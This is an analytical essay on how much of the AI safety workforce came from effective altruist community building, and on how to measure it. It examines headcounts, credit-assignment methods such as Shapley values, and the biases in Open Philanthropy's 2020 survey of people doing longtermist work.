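# How Much of the AI Safety Workforce Came from Effective Altruist Community Building

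## What it means to say effective altruism supplied the workforce

Effective altruism (EA) is both a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good and the community of people who try to act on the results. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, reports tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. Its examples of their work include malaria nets, campaigns against caging hens, pandemic preparedness and AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of keeping AI systems true to human values as they come to match or surpass human abilities. Since the 2010s, EA groups, conferences, career advisers and courses have also tried to bring people into paid work on the risks of advanced AI.

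It is hard to say how much of the AI safety workforce (the people paid to reduce risks from AI, in research, policy or supporting roles) "came from" EA, because the phrase has several meanings. It can mean that EA introduced people to the subject, that they credit EA with their choice of career, that they would be doing something else without it, or that EA deserves some fraction of the credit for their being in the field. Even for a single person, some of these can be true while others are false.

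### How AI risk became an EA cause

Concern about the dangers of AI is older than effective altruism. In the history Campos and Schiff give in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 the institute turned to the dangers of such a system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival, including AI. A subculture whose members are now called rationalists grew around Yudkowsky's writings and a shared blog, LessWrong. Effective altruism got its name only in 2011, from a group of Oxford academics, and overlapped more and more with the rationalists over the following years. So somebody who took up AI safety through LessWrong in 2009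 cannot have come through EA, but a survey question about "EA and EA-adjacent ideas" will group that person with members of student EA groups.

Not all of the movement's leaders were convinced at first that AI risk deserved attention. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation Open Philanthropy, first encountered the argument in 2007 and guessed that the relevant experts had good reasons for ignoring it. In *Three key issues I've changed my mind about* (2016), he explained that he no longer believed this. He had found no academic field responsible for the problem, and he thought the attention it had received was "significantly (though not exclusively) due to people in the effective altruism community". In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published the same year, he announced that the foundation would make the subject a major priority. He noted that most of the few organisations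 working on it had connections to EA, and that few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research. He hoped the foundation could help increase the number of people thinking about the risks, especially those with technical training. Growing the workforce was thus an explicit aim from the beginning, and EA's influence on the field is a result that a large funder intended.

What happened among ordinary members is less well documented. In a forum discussion, *What's the social historical story of EA's longtermist turn*, one contributor recalls drifting away after 2014 and returning in 2017 to a movement two or three times the size and far more concerned with existential risk. Another remembers leaders driving the change, as believers in AI risk won over one prominent figure after another from about 2015. A third attributes it to faster-than-expected progress in deep learning and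 a handful of key people who became worried. These are memories shared years later, but if they are roughly right, they matter for how much of the workforce EA supplied, because a student who joined an EA group to give money to malaria charities could leave it three years later with a plan to work on AI.

### What community building is, and who paid for it

Community building means work meant to bring people into a movement or field and keep them there. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, runs conferences (the best known are called EA Global), supports hundreds of student and city groups, and moderates an online forum. 80,000 Hours, a separate organisation, advises people on careers that tackle pressing problems. A free eight-week online course teaches newcomers the core ideas in small cohorts, and retreats bring promising people together in a house for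 a few days with others who already do the work. Some programmes go further and train researchers. Campos and Schiff describe SERI MATS, now called MATS, which pairs candidates with experienced mentors for about six months to teach them AI safety research skills.

These activities reach people at different stages. A university group may meet an eighteen-year-old with no opinion about AI, while a research programme mostly takes applicants who already want a job in AI safety but lack the skills or contacts. Measuring how people started will therefore favour groups and books, while measuring their last step before employment will favour training, regardless of which made a difference.

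The largest funder of all this was Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its grants list includes general support for the Centre of $2,688,000 in 2018 and $2,756,250 in 2019, along with several other grants of similar size (Open Philanthropy, *Centre for Effective Altruism*). Open Philanthropy was also the main grantmaker for work on extreme AI risk as a whole, with some $330 million in grants by 2023 on Campos and Schiff's count. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its community-building team has for some years preferred the term "capacity building", meaning any increase in the number and skill of people working on catastrophic risks, but Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic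 Risks Opportunities* still lists projects that strengthen the EA movement among those it supports.

When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that from 2015 it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". That may well be fair, though Yudkowsky's institute had by then been working in the field for a decade. Measurement matters because claims like this one are about what would have happened without the money, and are made by the people who gave it.

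A malaria charity can count deaths, but a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened cannot. As Campos and Schiff point out, it must rely on indirect indicators, and its choice of indicators depends on its theory of what helps. Whether people changed careers is one of the more tangible indicators available. Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people in 2020, most of them involved or interested in work aimed at the long-run future, and repeated the exercise in 2023. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose writes that the first survey was meant to help Open Philanthropy make better grants to support such people and increase their number. That was a sensible purpose, and it shaped the survey. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which routes into the work had done most for people it already thought promising, which it could learn without finding out what share of the whole field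 EA produced. It was also asking about its own grantees, in a field where it was the largest funder.

### The multiplier argument

People who think AI might be catastrophic usually justify spending time on student groups with the multiplier argument. You could spend some time on the work itself, or spend the same time getting an equally able friend to do that work for the rest of their career. Your friend will probably get more done over that career than you would have in the time you spent recruiting them.

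Suppose a researcher can spend one year on either research or recruitment. Doing research adds one year of work to the field. If she recruits instead, there is a probability *p* that she brings in one person as good as herself, who stays for 30 years and would otherwise never have joined. Recruitment therefore adds 30*p* years in expectation, which is more than research adds whenever *p* is above 1/30, or about 3 percent, a low threshold.

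The argument rests on two premises, and changing either can shift that threshold a lot. The first is that the researcher's own work would be no better than her recruit's. If a year of her work is worth ten of a typical recruit's, she needs a one in three chance of success for recruiting to be the better use of that year. The simple version of the argument also leaves out that good research attracts recruits by showing newcomers that there is something useful to do.

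The second premise is that deliberate effort can change what people do with their lives. Careers also depend on partners, money, chance meetings and the job market, and people who join the field after a fellowship or a weekend retreat may have already been going to join. If a recruit would have entered the field three years later anyway, recruitment gains three years of work instead of thirty, and the break-even probability rises from 3 percent to 33 percent. The benefit is also smaller if the recruit gives up other valuable work to join, and a clumsy recruiter can put off people who would have come by themselves. The whole case for community building depends on recruitment having a fairly large effect on careers, and funders have gathered most of their evidence to test whether it does.

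### One career, four answers

Suppose someone named Mira reads a popular book about thinking machines at 16, joins her university's EA group at 19, and takes an AI safety course at 21. At 23, a research organisation hires her. Did EA supply her to the AI safety workforce?

*First contact* is how and when a person first met the relevant ideas. For Mira that was the book, so if its author had nothing to do with the movement, effective altruism did not supply her by this measure. If we ask when she first heard about effective altruism rather than AI risk, the answer becomes the group, three years later. The answer can also depend on how the book is classified, even though Mira's memory stays the same. If it was Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Campos and Schiff would trace its ideas largely to the circles around the two older institutes, whereas *Effective altruism in depth* lists it among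 examples of effective altruism in practice. First contact is fairly easy to ask about, and people can often give an age. But plenty of teenagers read books about thinking machines and never work on AI safety, so it tells us little about why Mira did.

*Reported influence* is what a person says mattered to their path into the field. Asked at 24, Mira might put the course first, her friends from the EA group second and the book a distant third. By this measure, EA partly supplied her. Surveys capture reported influence better than they capture the other kinds, and it is informative because Mira knows things about her own decisions that no outsider does. But she may give more weight to recent and social experiences than to a paragraph that unsettled her at 16. Her answer may also depend on how the question is worded. Rose reports that asking respondents in different ways what had been important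 to them produced several measures of impact, which did not always rank the same things highest. And a survey of people who made it into the field will include hardly anyone who joined the same group and drifted away, or was repelled by it.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a subtraction:

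CounterfactualImpact(Agent) = Value(World) − Value(World without the Agent)

If Mira's university had had no EA group, she might have become a software engineer and never thought about AI risk again. In that case, the group's impact is her entire career in the field. Or the book might have left her restless enough to find the course by herself at 23 and get the job at 25. Then the group accelerated her career, and its impact is two years of her work. Or she might have found the course at 21 anyway, in which case the group only changed who her friends were. Mira could give the same survey answers in all three cases.

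Nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, so people who agree on every recorded fact can still disagree about its impact. Campos and Schiff give an example from the same funder, Open Philanthropy, which once granted $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped the company speed up AI development, and defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or a little earlier.

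If posts are scarcer than good candidates, EA could supply Mira in every ordinary sense without changing the number of people working on AI safety. Sempere imagines one post worth 100 units of impact and seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. If any one of them withdrew, another would take the job, so each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, while the organisation offering the post has a counterfactual impact of 100. The argument is weaker for real applicants, who differ in quality, but it still applies.

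*Share of credit* is the fraction of a joint result that we assign to each contributor. We need a rule for assigning it because counterfactual impacts do not have to add up to the total. If the group and the course were both indispensable to Mira's career, each has a counterfactual impact of one whole career, which makes two careers when there is only one. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

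Suppose Mira needed the course to get her job, and either the book or the EA group would have been enough to send her to it. She would still have got the job without the group, so the group's counterfactual impact is zero, and so is the book's by the same reasoning. Another way to divide the credit is to add the book, group and course in each of the six possible orders and count how often each one completes the path to the job. The course does this in four orders, and the book and the group do it in one each. The course therefore gets two thirds of the credit, and the book and the group get a sixth each despite having no counterfactual impact individually.

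The calculation changes again if EA people also ran the course. Adding the group's share to the course's gives EA five sixths of the credit. But if EA is treated as a single party from the outset, it gets all the credit, because EA without the book is enough to get Mira hired and the book without EA is not. Sempere finds the same sensitivity to how the parties are grouped in an example about vaccination. A shorter introduction, also titled *Shapley values*, makes the point that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct. The Shapley value has attractive properties (the shares add up to the total, and interchangeable contributors get equal amounts), but using it is a choice, and so is deciding which contributors to group as "EA".

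### Whether Mira is an effective altruist

None of this settles whether Mira belongs to the movement, which is a fifth question. People often confuse membership with the other four, usually by counting the self-described effective altruists at a research organisation and treating the total as EA's contribution.

Someone recruited through an EA group may never have called herself an effective altruist. She might have joined for the AI reading list, found the rest tiresome, and left with a job in AI safety. Or she might have adopted the label at 19 and dropped it at 24. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a writer on the EA Forum complains that some people whose work in AI safety grew out of EA have gone from not mentioning the connection to disparaging it. To the extent that this is happening, a count of members will understate how many people EA recruited, and the error will grow over time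 even if recruitment stays the same. A count of members can just as easily overstate the number, because it would include a machine learning researcher who took up AI safety for her own reasons, then met effective altruists at work and started attending their conferences.

There is also no agreed test for membership in effective altruism. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* describes a community of people who are committed to using reason and evidence to help others as effectively as possible, and who act on that commitment. *Effective altruism in depth* defines participation more broadly, including anyone who applies the movement's principles to look for better ways to help others, whatever they call themselves. By that definition, Mira is probably a participant, as are many people who have never heard of effective altruism. The 2020 survey dealt with this problem by asking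 respondents how engaged they were with EA separately from what had influenced them, so a person could credit an EA group with their career and still report little involvement in the movement.

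## Who counts as the AI safety workforce, and how many there are

EA's share of the AI safety workforce depends as much on the size of the workforce as on the number of people EA recruited. Suppose EA programmes recruited 330 people who now work in AI safety (the number is invented). They make up 30 percent of a workforce of 1,100, but only 11 percent of a workforce of 3,000. Both totals are defensible, so two people could agree on who EA recruited and still publish shares that differ by a factor of nearly three.

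The 11 percent figure also holds only if none of the extra 1,900 people came through EA. If 5 percent of them did, that adds 95 recruits and raises the share to 14 percent. Anyone who widens the definition of the workforce therefore has to look for EA recruits among the people they add, because surveys of the core can't be used to estimate how many there are.

Estimates of EA's share can also go wrong when the numerator and denominator come from different sources. In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that 400 people worked in AI safety. One of the earlier estimates he collected was that 450 highly engaged effective altruists were working on AI safety in 2021. Dividing 450 by 400 gives EA a share of about 113 percent, so the two figures don't describe the same population. The 450 presumably included people McAleese would not have counted, such as part-timers.

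### Counting organisations

McAleese's counts are the most detailed public ones. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical work on AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time job's worth of work, so two people at half time count as one.)

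He found organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on AI safety, guessing at a fraction where an organisation also did other things. The technical list has 70 entries with a total of 629 staff, or 604 without the three that have closed. He then plotted the totals by year and fitted curves to them. An exponential curve growing at 21 percent a year fitted the technical staff best, while a straight line fitted the non-technical staff.

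The growth curves are less reliable than the totals. McAleese's 2025 model assigns each organisation its current staff count from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers all appear in 2010, when the company was new. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. One reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research then, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

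Comparing McAleese's two headline totals has the opposite problem, because his list changed as well as the field. His count of non-technical staff rose from 100 to 500 in three years, which implies growth of about 71 percent a year, but he estimates that the group grew by roughly 30 percent a year. Some of the difference comes from whom he counted. In 2022, after readers objected, he cut his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, from 10 people to 4. In 2025 he listed it at 25. A researcher who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work bears on the governance of very powerful AI, which would reduce the 2025 figure to about six.

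Most of the other corrections would raise the count. McAleese listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18. The researcher also pointed out that the list leaves out Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety groups, and academics who work on safety more or less full time but don't belong to an organisation with safety in its name. He thought the result was really "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and McAleese agreed.

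Another reader tried to estimate the undercount after noticing that McAleese keeps revising his past figures upwards. His first count put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and his second put it above 100. The reader reckoned that if McAleese is still discovering people who have been in the field for years, the current number could be 50 to 100 percent higher than his estimate of 600 technical staff, or between 900 and 1,200. This correction is probably too big, because some of the revision came from McAleese's new model, as he pointed out in reply. But he also attributed it partly to a longer list, which is what you would expect if the earlier list had missed people.

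There seems to be no newer count of the same kind. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field listed a reliable headcount among the things its author wished somebody would publish. The closest alternative is a much looser estimate from 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, of "only a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI. Those challenges include a small group using AI to seize power as well as humans losing control of it. The estimate is too vague to use as a denominator, but it suggests that 3,000 is not an unreasonable one.

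### Companies, governments and universities

The AI companies declined to tell the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson how many safety staff they have, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to work out the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her March 2026 column, which Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees.

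Olson meant that number to sound small, but it is far higher than the roughly 105 people McAleese lists at those companies, counting both technical and governance staff. For Anthropic alone, Glass.ai found 119 people, while McAleese's technical list has 40. Using Glass.ai's figure for all those companies would raise McAleese's total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400.

Some of the gap comes from definitions. Glass.ai included people who keep the companies' products secure or stop chatbots from feeding users' delusions, along with temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Many of them may have no interest in AI catastrophe. The companies still called the estimates too low. Anthropic told Olson that all its key teams did safety work and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people doing it. The companies have an obvious reason to want a large number and offered none of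 their own, but the complaint is reasonable, because anyone doing a headcount must either include or leave out an engineer who spends two days a week making a model refuse dangerous requests and three making it faster.

Governments are a newer part of the workforce. McAleese lists 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American equivalent, together about an eighth of his total. A headcount includes both a civil servant who moved to one of these offices from consumer protection and somebody who came up through a student EA group and a policy fellowship, without distinguishing between them.

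Safety researchers at universities are even harder to count. The university research groups on the technical list add up to about 130 people. Each group is listed because its leader is known for safety work, so a professor with two students working on safety and eight on something else is easy to miss.

Including supporting roles can change the total as much as any of these. A 2023 estimate was that about 400 people worked directly on existential risk from AI (90 percent interval: 200 to 1,000), with a guess of another 800 in complementary roles. Including those 800 would triple the denominator and probably add to the numerator, since much of the recruiting and training for AI safety is itself EA community building.

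### Counting papers

A team working in 2026 started from research papers rather than lists of organisations. They took all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

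Safety papers rose from 9 of 2,701 (0.3 percent) in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 (8.3 percent) in 2026, with NeurIPS still to come. Their share grew about 25-fold and their number more than a hundredfold, while McAleese's curve for technical staff takes three to four years to double.

If each of the 999 papers had just two authors who appeared on no other, about 2,000 people would have contributed in one year, more than three times McAleese's figure for the technical workforce. Many of them will have written one safety paper and gone back to other things, so this would be a count of contributors rather than jobs.

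The safety class is also broad. Its largest topic is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 657 papers. Another 298 are on adversarial robustness, which mostly means stopping small, deliberate changes to an input from fooling a model. People can work on that for years because they want image classifiers to be reliable. The team classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, and they concede that the line between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. They did not try to score how much each paper mattered for catastrophic risk, because they had found that language models judge this badly and that people disagree about it.

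Few conference papers cover some of the work at the centre of the field. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. McAleese lists Redwood Research under AI control and counts ten people there. Only 26 papers are on policy and governance, because policy researchers don't usually submit their work to machine-learning conferences. The papers also exclude blog posts, preprints, workshop papers and reports, where a good deal of AI safety research appears.

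### Which way each count leans

The same team then searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in the full text of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found links in about 600 papers, roughly a quarter of those they could retrieve. The share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16 percent, in 2026. The established organisations are publishing more every year, but most of the growth is outside them.

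The 16 percent does not measure EA's share. The list of organisations included Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose researchers often have nothing to do with the movement. And somebody who took up interpretability because of a student EA group and is now doing a doctorate with an unlisted professor would be counted as unconnected. The search also missed about a tenth of affiliations, by the team's own estimate. Still, if most new authors have no visible tie to the older safety organisations, EA probably recruited a smaller share of them than of those organisations' staff.

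A list like McAleese's is biased in the other direction. He posted it on the EA Forum and LessWrong, thanked Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS for data, and got many of his corrections from people who read those sites. This is a sensible way to find AI safety organisations, but it favours the ones that EA recruits join, because those recruits hear about jobs through the same people and describe their work in the same words. A robustness group in Shenzhen or a standards team in a ministry is more likely to be missing, and more likely to have hired nobody through EA.

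Suppose the true workforce is 3,000 people, of whom 600, or 20 percent, came through EA. If a list compiled through EA and AI safety networks includes 80 percent of the EA recruits and 30 percent of everyone else, it contains 480 EA recruits and 720 others. EA's share of the list is then 40 percent, twice the true figure, even though everyone on the list belongs there. Surveying more people from the same list would only give a more precise estimate of 40 percent. Correcting the estimate would require knowing both coverage rates, which nobody has measured.

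The paper count would understate the EA share if EA recruits are more likely than others to go into policy, operations or research that they publish online. They probably are, but I can only guess by how much. My invented figures of 30 percent and 11 percent therefore describe different groups and aren't high and low estimates of the same share. The first covers people at organisations that this community recognises as doing AI safety, while the second covers a larger group, many of whom might not consider themselves part of the AI safety workforce.

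### Existing staff and new entrants

Even with an agreed definition of the workforce, "the share that came from EA" could mean the share of everyone now employed or the share of people who joined this year. These shares can differ a lot in a field that grows quickly.

Taking McAleese's totals at face value, the field grew from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Suppose, hypothetically, that nobody left and that EA recruited 60 percent of the original 400 (240 people) and 20 percent of the 700 newcomers (140 people). EA would then have recruited 380 of the 1,100, or 35 percent of existing staff, but only 20 percent of new entrants. The 35 percent is the relevant figure for who built the field. A funder deciding whether to pay for more student groups should care more about the 20 percent, and more still about what the next grant would add, which neither figure measures.

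EA's share can fall even while its recruitment speeds up. If EA recruited those first 240 people over ten years, it brought in an average of 24 a year, compared with about 47 a year over the next three years. Its recruitment rate nearly doubled, but its share fell because recruitment from other sources grew faster.

How long people stay also affects EA's share of the workforce. If EA supplies 30 percent of entrants each year and they stay ten years, while the others stay five, EA recruits will eventually make up 46 percent of the staff. A survey of current staff would then overstate EA's share of recruitment, though arguably not its share of the work, since people who stay longer do more of it.

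The number of entrants could also vary severalfold depending on whether people are counted when they start a fellowship, finish it or get hired. The spring 2026 review of hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's 2025 estimate of the entire workforce. They can't all be getting jobs in a field of that size, and some will have done more than one fellowship.

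If McAleese's totals are even roughly right, most people working in AI safety in 2025 had joined since 2022. Open Philanthropy's first survey, in 2020, provides data on people who were in the field before this growth.

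## Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people doing longtermist work

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked 217 people how they had come to be doing, or planning to do, longtermist work. This is work chosen for its effect on the long-run future, and includes AI safety, biosecurity and EA community building itself. The survey took about three hours and asked people for their life stories and their opinions of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. That year's open survey of the EA community, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had about ten times as many respondents but took roughly 20 minutes.

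### Whom Open Philanthropy invited

Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led the foundation's grantmaking on EA community building. They started with well-connected people whose judgement they trusted, in fields including technical AI safety, biosecurity, emerging technologies and community building, and asked these advisers to recommend others. Zabel then reviewed the names, using her own opinion and those of colleagues and a few more advisers.

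The ideal candidate for the survey did longtermist work or was interested in it, and had a career that Open Philanthropy or its advisers thought had high expected value. That opinion had risen a lot since mid-2017, either because the person was new or because they had become more impressive. The candidate also knew EA ideas, or someone in the community, well enough not to find a long personal questionnaire from Open Philanthropy strange.

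The team suggested two tests to show advisers how promising a person's career had to be. The adviser should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being magically and permanently barred from the field. The team expected advisers to interpret this guidance differently, and they probably did.

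Of the 242 people invited, 217 completed the survey, or about 90 percent. They each received $200, for themselves or for a charity, and where possible the invitation came from someone they knew. The 25 people who didn't reply can't have changed the results much, and the absence of people who were never invited matters far more.

McAleese's list of AI safety organisations had a similar bias, but familiarity with EA was close to a requirement for inclusion in this survey. Suppose a machine-learning professor started worrying about AI in 2018 after reading a technical paper and had never met an effective altruist. An adviser would have been less likely to know her, and Open Philanthropy would have been less likely to invite her if one did. The survey could have produced exactly the same results even if half of all good AI safety researchers had been like her.

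The survey also consists almost entirely of success stories, as Rose acknowledges. Suppose five respondents credit a student group that has had 50 members, and five credit another that has had 1,000. The two groups look equally good in the results, although the smaller one turned 20 times the share of its members into people Open Philanthropy wanted to hear from.

### A funder asking about its own grants

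The surveys of 2020 and 2023 were partly meant to evaluate the team's own grants, as Asya Bergal explains in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, a later account by Bergal's colleague Claire Zabel, gives 80,000 Hours as an example of what the team funded and puts the team's total commitments at about $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021.

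Open Philanthropy knew who had written each response, so respondents who worked for a grantee or hoped to apply for a grant had a reason to be polite about the foundation and the work it funded. Some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked at organisations on the list of 34. The leaders of several listed organisations, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave feedback on the survey's design. 80,000 Hours later listed the results among the main evidence it uses to judge its own impact.

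None of this means that anyone was dishonest. To get frank answers, the team provided an anonymous form for anything people didn't want to put their names to, and asked them to share even criticisms based only on a gut feeling. It is hard to tell from the outside whether that was enough, but the scores Open Philanthropy itself received give some idea.

### Which fields they worked in

The survey covered people in other fields as well as AI safety. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to aim for in the medium term. Three categories were for AI: technical work, policy, and a miscellaneous group that included forecasters and some staff at AI companies. Other respondents were heading for broader policy work, research on global priorities, or "meta" work, which mostly meant enlarging and improving the EA and rationalist communities. About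 15 percent had a clear interest or experience in more than one area, and Rose had to choose a category for them. The direction of another large group was unclear, partly because so many respondents were young.

The published scores pool all these people, so they don't show results for AI safety researchers alone. Pooling could matter most for the respondents who worked in community building. Someone who joins a student EA group and then makes a career of supporting student groups will naturally report that the group was important. The group did affect that person's career, but it added nobody to AI safety research unless the groups they now support lead people into it.

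Respondents were also unusual in their education and their engagement with EA. According to Rose's figures, 39 percent had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 68 percent had studied science, engineering or a related subject. About 44 percent had been undergraduates at one of the world's 15 top-ranked universities, compared with about 15 percent of people in the open EA survey of 2019. They also reported being much more engaged with EA than people in the open survey did, as one would expect when invitations go to people the EA community already knows.

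### Putting a number on a career

Open Philanthropy cared more about effects on the world than about effects on respondents, so it weighted each respondent by a guess at the altruistic value of their career. One person with a weight of 80 was supposed to be worth as much as two people with weights of 40. A programme therefore got twice as much credit for helping the person with 80 as for giving the same help to one of the others.

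The process was quick for what it was trying to measure. The team extracted each person's career history and plans from their answers and collected comments from advisers who knew them. One adviser, who had little personal knowledge of most of the 217 respondents, then gave each of them a number. Other advisers supplied their own numbers where they disagreed, and the team rescaled and averaged the numbers. Six respondents who worked at Open Philanthropy or had close ties to it all got the same weight, which avoided the awkwardness of ranking them.

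Most weights were below 100, and a few were much larger. People who had been in the work longer tended to get higher weights because they had had time to do something impressive, while the advisers assumed that newcomers they knew little about were closer to average. The weighted results therefore give more weight to whatever influenced more experienced people.

The team said the weights were uncertain and that it would give some people quite different ones if it repeated the exercise. When it dropped everyone with a weight of 25 or less, about 30 percent of respondents, the main results hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring about errors in the low weights. Errors in the high weights would be more worrying, because misjudging one career could shift a lot of credit, and this check doesn't test for them.

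### Four ways of asking what helped

The survey began with open questions. Respondents listed anything since the age of 11 that had increased their expected positive impact beyond what was normal for people of similar ability and background, such as their siblings or classmates. "Went to university" would usually not qualify. Open Philanthropy told them not to limit themselves to EA. They then picked the four factors that had mattered most, which produced 867 listings, ranging from conversations with a particular person to medical school and a generally altruistic mindset.

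For the *top factors* measure, the team counted how many of the 867 listings named each organisation, author, group or individual. Respondents could list anything, but the measure was noisy. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute and CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, ranked third to fifth on the unweighted version, yet each was listed by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents.

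Someone also read all the written responses in this part of the survey and recorded every item each person mentioned, whether or not it was among their final four. These *free-text mentions* draw on more data than the top factors do, but a book that somebody vaguely remembers liking counts as much as one that changed their life.

Next, respondents said how each of the 34 listed influences had affected them. Open Philanthropy converted their answers into *impact points*. "Slightly helped me to have positive impact" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the three corresponding answers for hindering were worth −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers at most three times.

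People could choose more than one answer for the same influence, in which case the team took the average. Suppose a respondent says that LessWrong both slightly hindered her and helped her. Her rating is

(−1 + 3) / 2 = 1

If her weight is 40, she adds 1 × 40 = 40 points to LessWrong's weighted total. A respondent with a weight of 400 who gave the same two answers would add 400. Summing over respondents gives

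WeightedPoints(influence) = Σ (respondent's weight × respondent's average rating)

The team then divided each influence's total by the combined total for all influences, so each final score is a share of that combined total. The scores would have been the same if every respondent had found everything on the list twice as helpful.

The scores also depend on the choice of 1, 3 and 10 points. If ten people with equal weights say that a podcast "helped", and three say that a retreat "helped a lot", both get 30 points. The retreat would get only 15 points if "helped a lot" were worth 5, and 60 if it were worth 20. There is no right value, because nobody knows how much more a respondent means by "a lot".

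Finally, respondents named the three influences from the list that had helped them most, and the team calculated the share of these *top influences* that each item received. Many answers in the survey involved more than one party, and the team divided the credit by judgement rather than by the Shapley value or another formula. For example, when somebody listed career coaching from 80,000 Hours, the team usually gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach.

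The four measures agreed less often than they should have. If people name something as one of the most important things in their life, and are then asked to pick the most important things from a list that includes it, they shouldn't pass it over for something they didn't name. In a sample of 50 responses that the team studied closely, about a fifth of people were inconsistent in this way.

The rankings differed most for Open Philanthropy, which came first or second when respondents were shown a list that included it, but 13th or 15th when they wrote about their own lives. Local and student EA groups came first or joint first in respondents' own accounts, but fourth or seventh when there was a list.

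The team recommended mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's own ranking, because respondents knew who would read their answers and may have been crediting it for work it had only funded. That was good advice, but the same worry applies to its grantees. The team pointed out that respondents may answer whether they like an organisation rather than whether it helped them. They may like it partly because their friends work there. But a list can also remind people of help they had forgotten, so the open questions aren't necessarily more accurate.

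The team suggested giving the four measures about equal weight. This helps with errors that differ between measures, such as the effect of seeing a list, but not with errors they share. All four depend on what the same 217 people remembered and were willing to tell a funder.

### Where the credit went

Around 45 to 50 percent of the top-factor listings were clearly related to EA or "EA-adjacent" ideas. About 38 percent of listings named a specific person or one of the 34 listed influences, and another 11 percent were recognisably about EA but less specific ("conversations with EAs", for example). The team reached its range by subtracting up to 5 percentage points from the 49 percent total to exclude named people who had nothing to do with the movement.

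This is the closest the survey comes to a figure for EA's overall contribution, but it is a share of listings, so it doesn't mean that half the respondents came from EA. The figure would be 50 percent if everyone had listed two EA factors and two others, in which case every respondent would have credited EA with something. It would also be 50 percent if half the respondents had listed four EA factors each and the rest had listed four other factors each.

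Respondents were chosen partly for their ties to EA, yet about half of what they listed was other things, such as a supportive family or an open mind. They also knew what the survey was about, which probably pushed the EA share up despite the instructions. But parents and temperament influence a person for many more years than a student society does, so it is quite impressive that the society's influence is comparable at all.

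The survey also defined "EA-adjacent" broadly, including all work on global catastrophic risks and the parts of rationalist thought concerned with improving the world. According to Rose's summary, seven influences did well across several measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about helping distant strangers inspired many effective altruists. The institute and all three writers predate the movement, so only the first three influences are products of EA community building in the ordinary sense, though the movement surely led some people to read those writers.

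OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong formed a second tier in Rose's summary, doing as well as the others on some measures and worse on others. OpenAI's place there shows what the weights could do. Its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their positive impact, so it scored far better on the weighted measures than on the unweighted ones. (They answered before the departures that led to the founding of Anthropic.)

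The employees may have been right, since a job at a leading AI company could well make a safety researcher more useful. But hiring someone is different from bringing them into the field, and people aren't very independent judges of their own employer. As with Sempere's seven applicants, somebody equally good might have taken the job instead. Several other organisations on the list also employed people in this line of work, and the same caution applies wherever their staff responded to the survey.

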